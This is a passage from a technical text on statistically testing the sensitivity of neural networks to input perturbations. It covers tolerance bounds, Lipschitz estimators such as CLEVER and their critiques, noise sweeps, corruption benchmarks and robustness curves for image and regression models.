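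Random tests can still give some information about the worst case. For each image, Baluta and colleagues found the largest ℓ∞ or ℓ2 radius at which PROVERO put the violation probability below about one in a thousand, and compared it with the smallest perturbation that an attack program needed. The correlation across images averaged about 0.86 for one attack and 0.84 for another, with 25 images per network. Random noise therefore gives a fair idea of which images are easier to attack, but not of how small a successful perturbation can be. They also tested a network with a certified radius for each image. At five times that radius, where the certificate no longer excludes an attack, fewer than about 1% of random perturbations flipped the label.

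Webb and colleagues accept that their measure, the violation probability, suits failures that arise by chance, and that a tester who faces an effective adversary may care more about the nearest counterexample. The violation probability is the right quantity for sensor noise, where a failure with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ will not occur in practice, but it is almost irrelevant when a person can choose the input. ISO/IEC has a separate clause for adversarial inputs, in which the tester runs attack programs with a fixed maximum perturbation and reports the misclassification rate. A successful attack shows that a counterexample exists, but a failed one does not show that a better program would also fail. A claim that no successful attack exists therefore needs a proof, such as the one that gives the Lipschitz radius of 0.03 for the linear gap.

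## Testing a sensitivity requirement from samples

A count of violations does not record how far each output moved. If the tolerance on a distance estimate is 0.5 metres, displacements of 0.51 metres and 40 metres each count as one violation. The failure rate in ISO/IEC's direct procedure is such a count. It is a valid test, but the displacements also show how close the network came to exceeding the tolerance, or by how much it exceeded it.

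### The mean, a high quantile and the maximum

Suppose three networks estimate the distance to the car in front, and a tester applies 1,000 random perturbations to the input of each.

| Network | Displacements | Mean | 95th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 m every time | 0.40 m | 0.40 m | 0.40 m |
| B | 0.05 m 900 times, 0.60 m 100 times | 0.105 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |
| C | 0.10 m 970 times, 4.00 m 30 times | 0.217 m | 0.10 m | 4.00 m |

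Network B has the lowest mean, C the lowest 95th percentile and A the lowest maximum. All three means are within a tolerance of 0.5 metres, but only A stays within it on every draw. Ranking by number of violations puts C (30) ahead of B (100), even though C exceeds the tolerance by 3.5 metres each time and B by 0.1 metres.

The mean is suitable when harm grows in proportion to the displacement, as with the fuel a controller wastes on unnecessary corrections. A high quantile is suitable when the system can tolerate a known share of bad outputs, for instance because a later step discards isolated outliers. If a single bad output can cause a crash, the maximum matters most, but it is the hardest of the three to estimate from samples. The largest displacement in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum, and it tends to rise with the number of draws, so a developer can get a smaller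 maximum by testing less. If one perturbation in 10,000 causes a large displacement, 1,000 draws miss it about 90% of the time.

### A bound from 59 draws

A sample can give an upper bound on a quantile without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. Let t be the 95th percentile of the displacement. A single random draw falls below t with probability at most 0.95, so 59 independent draws all fall below t with probability at most

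0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

The largest of 59 displacements therefore reaches or exceeds the 95th percentile at least 95% of the time. With 58 draws, it does so just under 95% of the time. If the largest of the 59 displacements is 0.42 metres, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of perturbations move the output by no more than 0.42 metres. Statisticians call this limit a distribution-free tolerance bound, where "tolerance" means the computed limit, not the one in the requirement.

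To bound the 99th percentile, the tester needs 299 draws, the same number as for showing that a violation probability is below 1%. A test on violations needs a tolerance set in advance, whereas here the bound comes from the sample, so it is useful early in a project, when engineers do not yet know what tolerance is realistic.

The bound can be loose, because half the time the largest of 59 displacements lies above the 98.8th percentile. With a larger sample, the tester can use a less extreme value. The second largest of 93 displacements gives the same guarantee, and so does the 39th largest of 1,000.

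The bound does not cover the remaining 5% of perturbations. Network C's output changes by 4 metres on 3% of all perturbations, and 59 draws miss all of these 17% of the time (0.97⁵⁹). The tester then reports a bound of 0.10 metres, which is correct for the 95th percentile but does not cover the 4-metre changes. The draws must also be independent, so a bound for photographs in general needs 59 photographs with one perturbation each.

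### Showing that a change is small

An equivalence test starts from the null hypothesis that the change is at least as large as the tolerance. Suppose noise changes a network's distance estimates for 100 photographs by an average of +0.05 metres, counting decreases as negative, with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres. The tolerance for the average change is ±0.2 metres. The tester runs two one-sided tests and must reject both the hypothesis that the average change is +0.2 metres or more and the hypothesis that it is −0.2 metres or less. At an error rate of 5%, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies inside the tolerance. The interval runs from −0.08 to +0.18 metres, so the network passes.

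If the same average and spread came from only 25 photographs, the interval would widen to between −0.22 and +0.32 metres, and the network would fail. The change is not significant in either sample under an ordinary test against "no change". With 10,000 photographs, the same change of 0.05 metres would be highly significant, although its interval of 0.04 to 0.06 metres would be well inside the tolerance. So we can't judge from significance whether a change is small enough.

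Positive and negative changes cancel in this average. If the changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 metres, a typical estimate moves by about 0.64 metres, more than three times the tolerance. The test therefore shows only that noise does not push the estimates consistently in one direction. To test how far the estimates move, the tester has to average the displacements, which are never negative, and check that the upper confidence bound on their mean is below the tolerance.

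For an output with a limited range, such a bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality. If no displacement can exceed M, then with 95% confidence

true mean ≤ sample mean + M · √(ln 20 / 2n)

A confidence lies between 0 and 1, so M is 1, and with 1,000 draws the upper bound on the mean is the sample mean plus 0.039. A sample mean of 0.03 gives a bound of 0.069, which passes with a tolerance of 0.10. Without a limit on the output's range, no such bound exists. If one perturbation in a million moved the output by a million metres, it would add a metre to the mean, and 1,000 draws would miss it 99.9% of the time.

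A network can pass a test on the mean displacement and still violate the requirement on many perturbations. For example, the mean is 0.069 if 69% of perturbations move the confidence by 0.10 and the rest leave it unchanged. If the requirement applies to each perturbation, the tester needs to count violations or bound a quantile instead.

A test on the mean displacement cannot confirm exact invariance. With a tolerance of zero, the null hypothesis is that the mean displacement is zero or more, which is true of every network because a distance cannot be negative. A test with an error rate of 5% rejects a true null at most 5% of the time, so even a perfectly invariant network would fail at least 95% of the time at any sample size.

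Changing the null hypothesis to "more than zero" does not help. For any number of draws, some network changes its output so rarely that the sample almost certainly contains only zeros. The test has to fail that network at least 95% of the time, so it must fail a perfectly invariant network, whose samples are all zeros, about as often. The tester therefore has to choose a small positive tolerance or, as with labels, a positive limit on the violation probability.

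### Why sampled slopes are too low

The obvious estimate of a Lipschitz constant over a region is the largest ratio of output change to input change in a sample. This estimate can be too low but never too high, because the sample may miss the largest ratio in the region. An underestimate is unsafe because it overstates the stable radius. For example, an estimate of half the true constant doubles the claimed radius.

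The shortfall arises partly because random perturbations rarely point in the direction in which the score gap changes fastest. For the linear score gap over 10,000 pixels discussed earlier, they typically give a slope of only about 0.01, although the ℓ2 constant is 1. Weng and colleagues, who proved the formula for the stable radius, avoid this problem by sampling gradients. The constant over a ball equals the largest gradient norm inside it, where the norm is the ordinary length of the gradient for ℓ2 perturbations and the sum of its absolute entries for ℓ∞. For the linear gap, a single gradient gives the exact constant.

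They compared their method with one from 1996 that uses slopes between pairs of points. On one network for handwritten digits, with a randomly chosen rival class, the 1996 method estimated an average safe ℓ2 radius of 9.6. An attack had flipped the labels with perturbations averaging 2.0, so the estimate was far too high.

Even when a tester computes gradients, the sampled points can miss the region where the gradient is largest. If the gradient norm is 6 in most of the ball but 60 in a thousandth of its volume, 1,000 random points all miss the steep part 37% of the time. When that happens and the score gap is 3, the tester claims a radius of 0.5, although the true constant of 60 guarantees only 0.05.

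### CLEVER and the staircase

To estimate the part of the distribution that the samples missed, Weng and colleagues developed CLEVER, short for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness". For one input and one rival class, the program works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in a ball around the input and compute the gradient norm of the score gap at each.
2. Keep only the largest norm, and repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
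3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima.
4. Take the upper end point of the fitted distribution as the Lipschitz constant, and divide the score gap by it. The result, capped at the radius of the ball, is the CLEVER score.

The reverse Weibull distribution gives the probability that a maximum is at most y as

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a

where a is the upper end point, b sets the spread and c the shape. A theorem of extreme value theory says that the maxima of large independent samples, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families of distributions, if they approach a non-degenerate one at all. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper end, as the gradient norm must.

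The theorem justifies the Weibull fit less well for networks built from ReLUs, units that output either zero or their input, whichever is larger. Such a network is linear within each of a finite number of regions, so its gradient takes finitely many values. With enough draws, nearly every maximum would equal the largest value exactly, and the limit would be a single point instead of a Weibull curve. In practice there are so many regions that the maxima look continuous. A goodness-of-fit test rejected the Weibull distribution for fewer than 7% of images on every network, but this shows only that the curve fits the observed maxima, and the end point lies beyond them.

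On two of three large ImageNet networks, for at least 96% of images, the score was below the size of the smallest perturbation that the attacks found. On the third, Inception-v3, it was above that size for up to 25% of images, depending on the rival class. The score was therefore too large to be a guaranteed radius for those images, though Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small. The method is practical for large networks but can take a lot of computing time. One batch of 1,024 points took 8.9 seconds on Inception-v3, so 500 batches take about 74 minutes for one image and one rival class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

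Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample begins with a network g that small perturbations can easily fool, and puts a rounding step in front of it:

f(x) = g(h(x)), where h(x) = ceil(255x)/255

The function h is a staircase with 255 steps that changes each pixel by at most 1/255, so attacks larger than a step still work. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient of f is zero at almost every randomly sampled point. The estimated constant is therefore zero, and the score reaches its cap.

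The theory behind CLEVER covers only Lipschitz functions, and this f is not Lipschitz because it jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz. If the ramps occupy a trillionth of each step, their slope is about a trillion. A full CLEVER run on a small colour photograph with 3,072 input values samples about 1.6 billion values, and the chance that any of them falls on a ramp is about 0.16%. The estimate is therefore almost always zero, even though the true Lipschitz constant is very large.

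Goodfellow also argues that ordinary rounding can have the same effect. A digital computer stores numbers with finite precision, so any non-constant function it computes changes in jumps. The output of a sigmoid unit levels off for large inputs and can become so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER does not detect when this happens, so a good score could mean either that the network is robust or that the measurement has failed.

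Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied to Goodfellow's paper six months later, in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (October 2018). They point out that CLEVER takes gradients of the raw scores, which avoids the flat parts of the final softmax, and that its many random points are likely to fall outside any small region with useless gradients. As for the staircase, they argue that developers who use CLEVER know how their own network processes its input, so they can run the image through the staircase as usual but treat the staircase as the identity function when they compute the gradient.

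The test used 100 ImageNet photographs and the DenseNet-121 network, with the input either left unrounded or rounded by one of two methods, coarser colours or JPEG compression. With a random rival class, the average score was 0.356 without rounding, 0.262 with coarser colours and 0.278 with JPEG compression, so neither method had inflated the scores.

The reply deals only with known staircases, and Goodfellow had already conceded that a user who is aware of the cause can remove it. It leaves silent failures unsolved, because a user has to know about a flat step before replacing its gradient. Reading the raw scores does not help either if the flat units are inside the network. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring how strongly a network hides its gradients, so that testers could detect the problem without designing a special attack each time.

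Weng and colleagues also proposed a second version of the score for smooth networks, which uses curvature. If γ is the score gap, b the gradient norm at the input and a the largest curvature in the ball, then

gap at x + v ≥ γ − b‖v‖ − ½a‖v‖²

Only a, the curvature estimate, has to come from sampling, since b is a single exact gradient. On a small photograph classifier, with the least likely class as the rival, the two versions had similar average scores, 0.057 for the original and 0.051 for the new one, while an attack needed perturbations averaging 0.310. The new version still relies on a sampled maximum to estimate curvature, so it has the same weakness as the original.

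### What exact values show

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, made it possible to check such estimates against the exact value. Their program, LipMIP, represents each ReLU as an on/off variable and uses a standard optimization solver to find the largest gradient norm. They used it on networks with 60 hidden units that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and on slightly larger networks trained on artificial data. The table gives the relative error of each method.

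| Method | Type of result | Digits | Artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient norm | Lower bound | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | Estimate | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0% | 0% |
| Simplified LipMIP, without strict on/off variables | Upper bound | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip, which bounds each entry of the gradient | Upper bound | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP, a convex relaxation | Upper bound | +114% | +39% |
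| Product of the layers' largest stretch factors | Upper bound | +213% | +997% |

On the digits, fitting the extreme-value distribution made little difference. CLEVER's constant was 37% too low, which makes the radius about 59% too large. On the artificial data the constant was 28% too high, which makes the radius too small but safe. A tester could not have determined from the output which error had occurred. The upper bounds always give a safe radius, but a bound ten times too high makes the radius ten times too small.

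The exact program took about a minute on average for these tiny networks, and its running time can grow exponentially with network size. Jordan and Dimakis also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that the best error factor a fast algorithm can guarantee grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. Small networks are therefore useful for checking estimators, but good results on them do not establish accuracy on large ones.

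Later work has reduced this limitation but not removed it. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) compute an upper bound and give a test that can confirm when it is exact. Their method is intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the input. In their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) conclude that sampling methods such as CLEVER scale well and are often close but provide no formal certificate, while methods with stronger guarantees need far more computation. They also show that softmax has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of ½, not 1 as earlier work had reported, so a proven bound on the sensitivity of the raw scores gives a bound half as large for the probabilities.

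### Scores for comparing models

The draft of Part 3 includes this kind of estimate under "separability metrics". ISO/IEC's example is *SMART*, a 2022 framework by Xiong and Zhang. According to ISO/IEC, the framework evaluates robustness by estimating a local Lipschitz constant and applying extreme value theory, a description that would fit CLEVER equally well. ISO/IEC recommends using such methods to compare models and "not in isolation as an absolute assessment of the robustness".

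The advice is partly sound, because an estimate with an unknown error cannot show that a network meets a stated limit. But a comparison is reliable only if the errors are similar for both models. If CLEVER were 37% too low for one network and 28% too high for another, two networks with the same true constant would appear to differ by a factor of two. Those errors came from different tasks, so the mismatch within one task may be smaller. But Jordan and Dimakis found that the estimators' errors grew as a network trained, so even two versions of one network may not be comparable. A model with hidden gradients would be ranked as the less sensitive one. Before relying on a ranking, a tester should at least run the same attack program on both models and check that it gives the same order.

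Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, wanted a measure that does not depend on units. Changing the pixel scale from 0–1 to 0–255 makes every gradient 255 times smaller without changing the network's behaviour. Their influence measure divides the change in a chosen quantity f by the change in all the class probabilities together. For a small step in direction h, it is the largest value over all h of

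(rate of change of f)² / Σₖ pₖ · (rate of change of log pₖ)²

where pₖ is the probability of class k. A change of units affects the top and bottom equally and cancels out.

Unfortunately, the steepness of the network cancels out too. Shu and Zhu set f to −log p, where p is the probability of the predicted class. If small changes to the input can move the class scores freely relative to one another, as one would expect with 3,072 inputs and ten classes, the largest ratio occurs when all the other classes change at the same relative rate. The measure then simplifies to

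(1 − p) / p

The measure is about 0.01 for a prediction with 99% confidence, whether a given perturbation moves the scores slightly or a hundred times as far. In this setting, it gives the same information as the confidence. That may explain why the measure was good at finding ambiguous training images, one of its intended uses, but it also makes the measure unsuitable for testing a sensitivity requirement.

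Their results include a real case where a quantile and the maximum rank two networks differently. On the CIFAR-10 training images, DenseNet121 did better than ResNet50 at every reported percentile of the measure up to the 99th (0.099 against 0.316 at the 99th), but its maximum, the value on its single worst image, was worse (2.533 against 2.160).

### Entropy and dropout

The draft of Part 3 also lists Shannon entropy and Monte Carlo dropout as measures, and treats low values of either as a sign of robustness. Both describe uncertainty at a single input, whereas sensitivity compares the outputs for two inputs.

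The entropy of a network's class probabilities is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy of a network's output does not measure how much noise changes that output. Suppose a two-class network gives "car" 90% and "truck" 10%, and noise reverses the two. The entropy is 0.33 nats before and after, although each probability has changed by 80 percentage points and the label has flipped. A network that always gives both classes 50% has the highest possible entropy, 0.69 nats, but its output never changes. Entropy can also fall without any gain in stability, for example when a developer scales up all the scores before they are converted to probabilities.

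Entropy is somewhat related to stability, since high entropy often means a small gap between the top scores. But the stable radius depends on that gap divided by the Lipschitz constant, and entropy gives no information about the constant.

Monte Carlo dropout switches off units at random while the input stays fixed, so the variance it produces does not measure sensitivity to the input. The variance is zero if none of the switched-off units affects the output, even if the output changes steeply with the input. If a network's output is the average of ten units that always produce 1, switching some of them off changes the output, but perturbing the input does not.

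A tester can compute either quantity before and after a perturbation and compare the two values. If the perturbation swaps the probabilities of "car" and "truck", the entropy stays the same, so comparing entropies misses the change. Comparing the class probabilities directly detects it and needs no more runs of the network.

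## Noise sweeps: raising the perturbation until the output changes

In a noise sweep, the tester raises the noise step by step and repeats the measurement at each level, which produces a curve. A test at only one level doesn't show what happens at the next level up. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 gives random noise of increasing magnitude as its first example of how to evaluate stability, but leaves the test design open.

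### Running a sweep

For photographs with pixel values from 0 to 1, a sweep has five steps:

1. Choose the noise family and its unit, for example independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value.
2. Choose a grid of magnitudes, starting at σ = 0.
3. Choose how many noise draws each photograph gets at each magnitude.
4. Decide what to do with pixel values that the noise pushes below 0 or above 1.
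5. Run the network on every noisy copy, and plot the flip rate, the accuracy or the output displacement against σ.

Testing at σ = 0 checks the test itself, because any label that flips there was changed by something other than the noise. To choose the other levels, the tester can do a short trial run that doubles σ each time (0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and so on), then draw fresh noise for a finer grid around the levels where the output starts to change.

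The fourth step, clipping pixels to the valid range, changes the noise. At σ = 0.5, it removes half of a black pixel's noise values. The root-mean-square change falls from 0.5 to 0.34, and the pixel becomes brighter by about 0.2 on average, so on a dark photograph the sweep partly tests brightening. Clipping also makes the higher noise levels more alike, because more pixels end up fully black or fully white. Without clipping, the noise stays Gaussian, but the images can contain pixel values that no camera can produce. Either choice is defensible, but the two curves are not comparable, so a report should state whether the tester clipped the images.

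The way noisy images are stored can also change the result. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested a network on the strongest Gaussian noise in a public benchmark. The network was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory and 10% accurate on the benchmark's published JPEG files. For one image, the label changed from "space shuttle" at 99% confidence to "submarine" at 52%, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

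### The curve for a flat boundary

Suppose the gap between the top two scores is linear, g(x) = w · x + b, so the boundary where the label changes is flat. Its distance from x is r = g(x)/‖w‖₂. Adding Gaussian noise v changes the gap by w · v, which is itself Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The label flips when this change is −g(x) or lower, so

P(flip) = Φ(−g(x) / (σ‖w‖₂)) = Φ(−r/σ)

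where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, because only the part of the noise that points along w affects the gap.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With r = 1 and σ = 0.5, the flip probability is Φ(−2), or about 2.3%. The noise vector has a typical length of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194. So the label stays the same under nearly 98% of these noise perturbations, but a perturbation of length 1 in the right direction flips it.

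The formula can also be used to estimate the distance to the boundary from the flip rate. A flip rate of 2.3% at σ = 0.5 suggests a distance of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The certified radius in randomized smoothing has the same expression, but for the original network the estimate is exact only if the boundary is flat.

### Reading a curve

For a single input, the predicted flip rate is 0.00003% at σ = r/5, 0.13% at r/3, 2.3% at r/2 and 16% at r, and it approaches 50% under very heavy noise. A flip rate near zero at low noise is therefore weak evidence of stability. For example, with r = 1 and σ = 0.2, a thousand draws would almost certainly produce no flips.

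The right-hand end of the curve depends on what the network does when noise hides the input. In *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2021) added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to galaxy images. They tested two networks that look for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy. Under heavy noise, network A gave both lenses and other galaxies a score of about 0.5, while network B scored every image as increasingly unlikely to show a lens. On a test set with equal numbers of lenses and other galaxies, the networks' overall accuracy fell to the same level, so the difference was visible only with a separate curve for each class. In a real survey, fewer than one galaxy in 1,000 is a lens, and Jacobs and colleagues expect network B to raise fewer false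 alarms but miss more lenses.

Curves of two networks can also cross. Suppose every image for network A is at distance 1 from a flat boundary, while for network B half the images are at distance 0.5 and half at distance 3. The formula gives these flip rates:

| Noise σ | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 7.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.5% |
| 2 | 30.9% | 23.4% |

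Network A flips fewer labels at low noise and B flips fewer at high noise, so which has the better average over the whole curve depends on where the tester stopped the sweep. The comparison needs to weight each noise level by how often it occurs in use. If σ is 0.25 for 95% of inputs and 2 for the rest, A flips 1.5% of labels and B 2.3%. If the two levels are equally common, A flips 15.4% and B 12.3%.

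Measured curves cross in the same way. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, added noise inside a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. They matched the noise to the changes that either an attack program or Gaussian noise causes at the same layer. Noise matched to the attack gave higher accuracy at attack strength 0.04 (72% versus 69%), but lower accuracy at strength 0.18 (25% versus 33%).

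### Many levels at once

A sweep with 100 levels gives 100 confidence intervals. If each is correct 95% of the time and the levels use independent noise, all 100 are correct only 0.6% of the time. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of levels. The intervals then support claims about any level, even one chosen after seeing the curve. For a level with 1,000 draws and no flips, this raises the upper bound on the violation probability only from 0.30% to 0.76%.

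A tester who only wants the highest level that the network passes can avoid even this extra work by starting at the lowest level, requiring 299 draws without a flip at each level, and stopping at the first failure. The chance of wrongly passing one or more levels is then at most 5%, however many levels there are. To pass any level wrongly, the network must pass the lowest level at which its violation probability is 1% or more, and that happens at most 5% of the time.

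Testing networks on the same noise makes comparisons between them more precise. The tester draws one set of standard Gaussian vectors z, adds σz to the images at each noise level σ, and gives every network the same noisy copies. Suppose network A's output changes on 100 of 1,000 copies and network B's on 120. If each network was tested on separate noise, the difference of 2 percentage points has a standard error of 1.4 points, so it could easily be chance. Now suppose both networks were given the same copies, and 90 of them changed both outputs. Then 10 copies changed only A's output and 30 changed only B's. The standard error falls to 0.6 points, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

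The drawback is that errors at neighbouring levels become similar, so the whole curve can be too high or too low and still look smooth. A band that covers the entire curve solves this. For each z, the tester records the lowest σ at which the label flips. The share of draws that have flipped by each σ is then a cumulative distribution, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a 95% band of

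± √(ln 40 / 2n)

around it. For 1,000 independent draws this is ±4.3 percentage points, whatever the number of levels. This curve counts a draw as flipped even if its label returns to the original at a higher σ.

### Random noise and the worst case

The flat-boundary formula predicts a large gap between random and worst-case perturbations. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) related the two for linear classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to curved boundaries. If the boundary is flat enough, an input has to move about √d times as far in a random direction as in the worst-case direction before its label changes, where d is the number of input values. For the 224 by 224 image, √d is about 388.

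Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker who can search only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The smallest successful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times the worst-case one. If m is 1% of d, the factor is only 10, so small, mostly random noise can still flip the label if an attacker controls a little of it. They checked this on four networks with 1,000 images each. At m = d/100, the measured perturbation was on average 1.04 to 1.10 times the predicted size.

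Those measurements go no lower than 1% of the dimensions, and the theorem's condition becomes stricter as m falls. For a single random direction in the 224 by 224 image, the boundary must be so flat that a ball with a radius more than 750,000 times the distance to the boundary fits against it on either side. Fawzi and colleagues inspected two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, and their estimate of the curvature met the condition for m at 0.1% of d. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the √d rule may hold even where the condition fails. However, these experiments support the rule less directly for fully random noise.

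Ford and colleagues tested fully random noise. For each image they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, and used a flat boundary to predict the distance of the nearest error:

distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ 2.33σ

At σ = 0.1, the predicted distance to the nearest error is 0.23. For a small colour image with 3,072 input values, noise at that σ has a typical length of 5.5, more than 20 times the predicted distance. Ford and colleagues then used an attack program to search for the nearest error. Across several networks for small and large photographs, the distance it found was close to the prediction for most images. The largest deviations came from an adversarially trained network, whose nearest errors were further away than predicted.

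One photograph of a panda illustrates both the rule and its limits. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the rule predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When Ford and colleagues let the attack aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, which the network labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. A prediction based on one wrong class can therefore miss a much closer error in another.

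Ford and colleagues conclude that small adversarial perturbations are unsurprising, given how often networks fail under noise. Their argument uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a decision boundary of any shape. If a network misclassifies a share μ of copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and μ is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). At σ = 0.1, an error rate of 1% limits this median distance to 0.23, and raising it to 0.5 would require an error rate of at most 0.00003%.

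However, the theorem applies to the noisy copies, not the original photograph. Errors could make up 1% of the noisy copies even if they all lay at a distance of 5 or more from the original. The claim about originals therefore depends on the measurements, and Ford and colleagues report an exception. On handwritten digits, adversarial training made a network more stable under small perturbations without improving its accuracy on noisy images. They attribute this to a boundary that is not close to flat.

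A noise sweep also needs no gradients, so it can expose a network that seems stable only because it hides its gradients, the problem Goodfellow raised about CLEVER. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences this way, including JPEG compression and random resizing, which other researchers had shown to work by hiding gradients. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The check can also wrongly flag a network, as it would the digit network, which did become more stable under small perturbations.

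### Corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C benchmark made the sweep a standard test for image classifiers. It covers 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and changes in contrast, each at five severities. The severities have no common unit, so treating severity 3 of fog and severity 3 of noise as equally strong relies on Hendrycks and Dietterich's judgement.

Ford and colleagues used it to compare two versions of the Inception v3 network, one trained on images with added Gaussian noise. The table gives the accuracy averaged over the five severities, with the corruptions applied in memory. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor, and impulse noise replaces scattered pixel values with extreme ones.

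| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% |
| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Training on Gaussian noise helped about as much with the other two types of noise as with Gaussian noise itself, but lowered accuracy on fog and contrast changes. Despite these two losses, average accuracy over all the corruptions that could be run rose from 45.0% to 52.6%. Adversarial training had a similar drawback on small photographs. At the most severe contrast change, the adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 86% for an ordinary network.

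Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that training on one type of noise did not carry over to another, so the gains for shot and impulse noise probably depend on how closely these resemble Gaussian noise. Preble and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026. Shaping the internal noise of their clothing network with one image change usually gave little or no benefit when they tested the network on another. The exceptions were related pairs, such as Gaussian and impulse noise, or brightness and snow. The Inception figures are from 2019 and are a poor guide to the accuracy of current models, but the lack of transfer is a reason to sweep each type of noise separately.

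### Robustness curves for regression

For a regression network, the vertical axis is an error or a displacement. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the true values. They raise σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with σ = 1 equal to one standard deviation of each numeric input. Categories such as gender stay unchanged. At each σ they estimate the smallest θ for which

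P(MSE under noise ≤ θ) ≥ 0.95

Their robustness curve plots θ divided by the error without noise, so a height of 2 means the error has doubled. The error compares outputs with true values, so the curve measures performance drop.

They then fit each curve with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used for growth:

f(σ) = d + (a − d) · exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

Here d is the lower limit, a the upper limit, b the steepness and c the noise level at which the error grows fastest. The fits all have R² above 0.99. To compare networks, Levene and Harris rescale every curve to run from 0 to 1, which removes a and d. A network's index is the share of the noise range over which its rescaled curve is below another network's, averaged over all the other networks.

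They applied this to two small regression tasks and three classification tasks. For classification they replaced the MSE with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label. The third column of the table gives the values of their fitted curves at σ = 1, with noise on every numeric input.

| Task | σ at which the error doubles | Error at σ = 1, as a multiple of the error without noise | Index (1 is best) |
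|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer death rate by year | 0.055 | 94 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.073 | 52 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.303 | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | above 1 | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.153 | 29 | 0.17 |

Levene and Harris conclude that the cancer death network is the most robust, although its error doubles at the lowest noise level and grows the most. This is because the index rescales each curve by its own upper limit, so it measures how late in the sweep the curve rises rather than how much error the noise causes. At σ = 0.5, the cancer death network's fitted error is 26 times its starting value, but this is only 11% of the way to its upper limit of 242. The heart disease network's error is 1.5 times its starting value, which is 37% of the way to its limit of 2.2. The cancer death curve is therefore lower after rescaling. The limit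 of 242 is also an extrapolation, because the curve has reached only 94 when the sweep ends.

The unscaled curves are more useful, but they too should be shown with the starting error. The digit network starts with a Brier score of 0.014 and the heart disease network with 0.106, so even when the digit network's error has doubled, it is only about a quarter of the heart disease network's error without noise. Levene and Harris tested the two regression networks on the same 31 data points they had used for training, which probably makes the starting error too low and the multiples too high.

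### The robustness margin

A tester can find the critical magnitude of each input, the largest perturbation size at which its label is still stable, instead of averaging over inputs at each level. In *Robustness Margin* (2025), Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues proposed summarizing these values by a low quantile. If the 5% quantile is 0.03, 95% of correctly classified inputs are stable up to size 0.03. They write σ for the 5%, which is unrelated to the σ of Gaussian noise. The tester chooses an acceptable share of unstable inputs and calculates the perturbation size from the data, whereas robust accuracy is measured at a fixed size.

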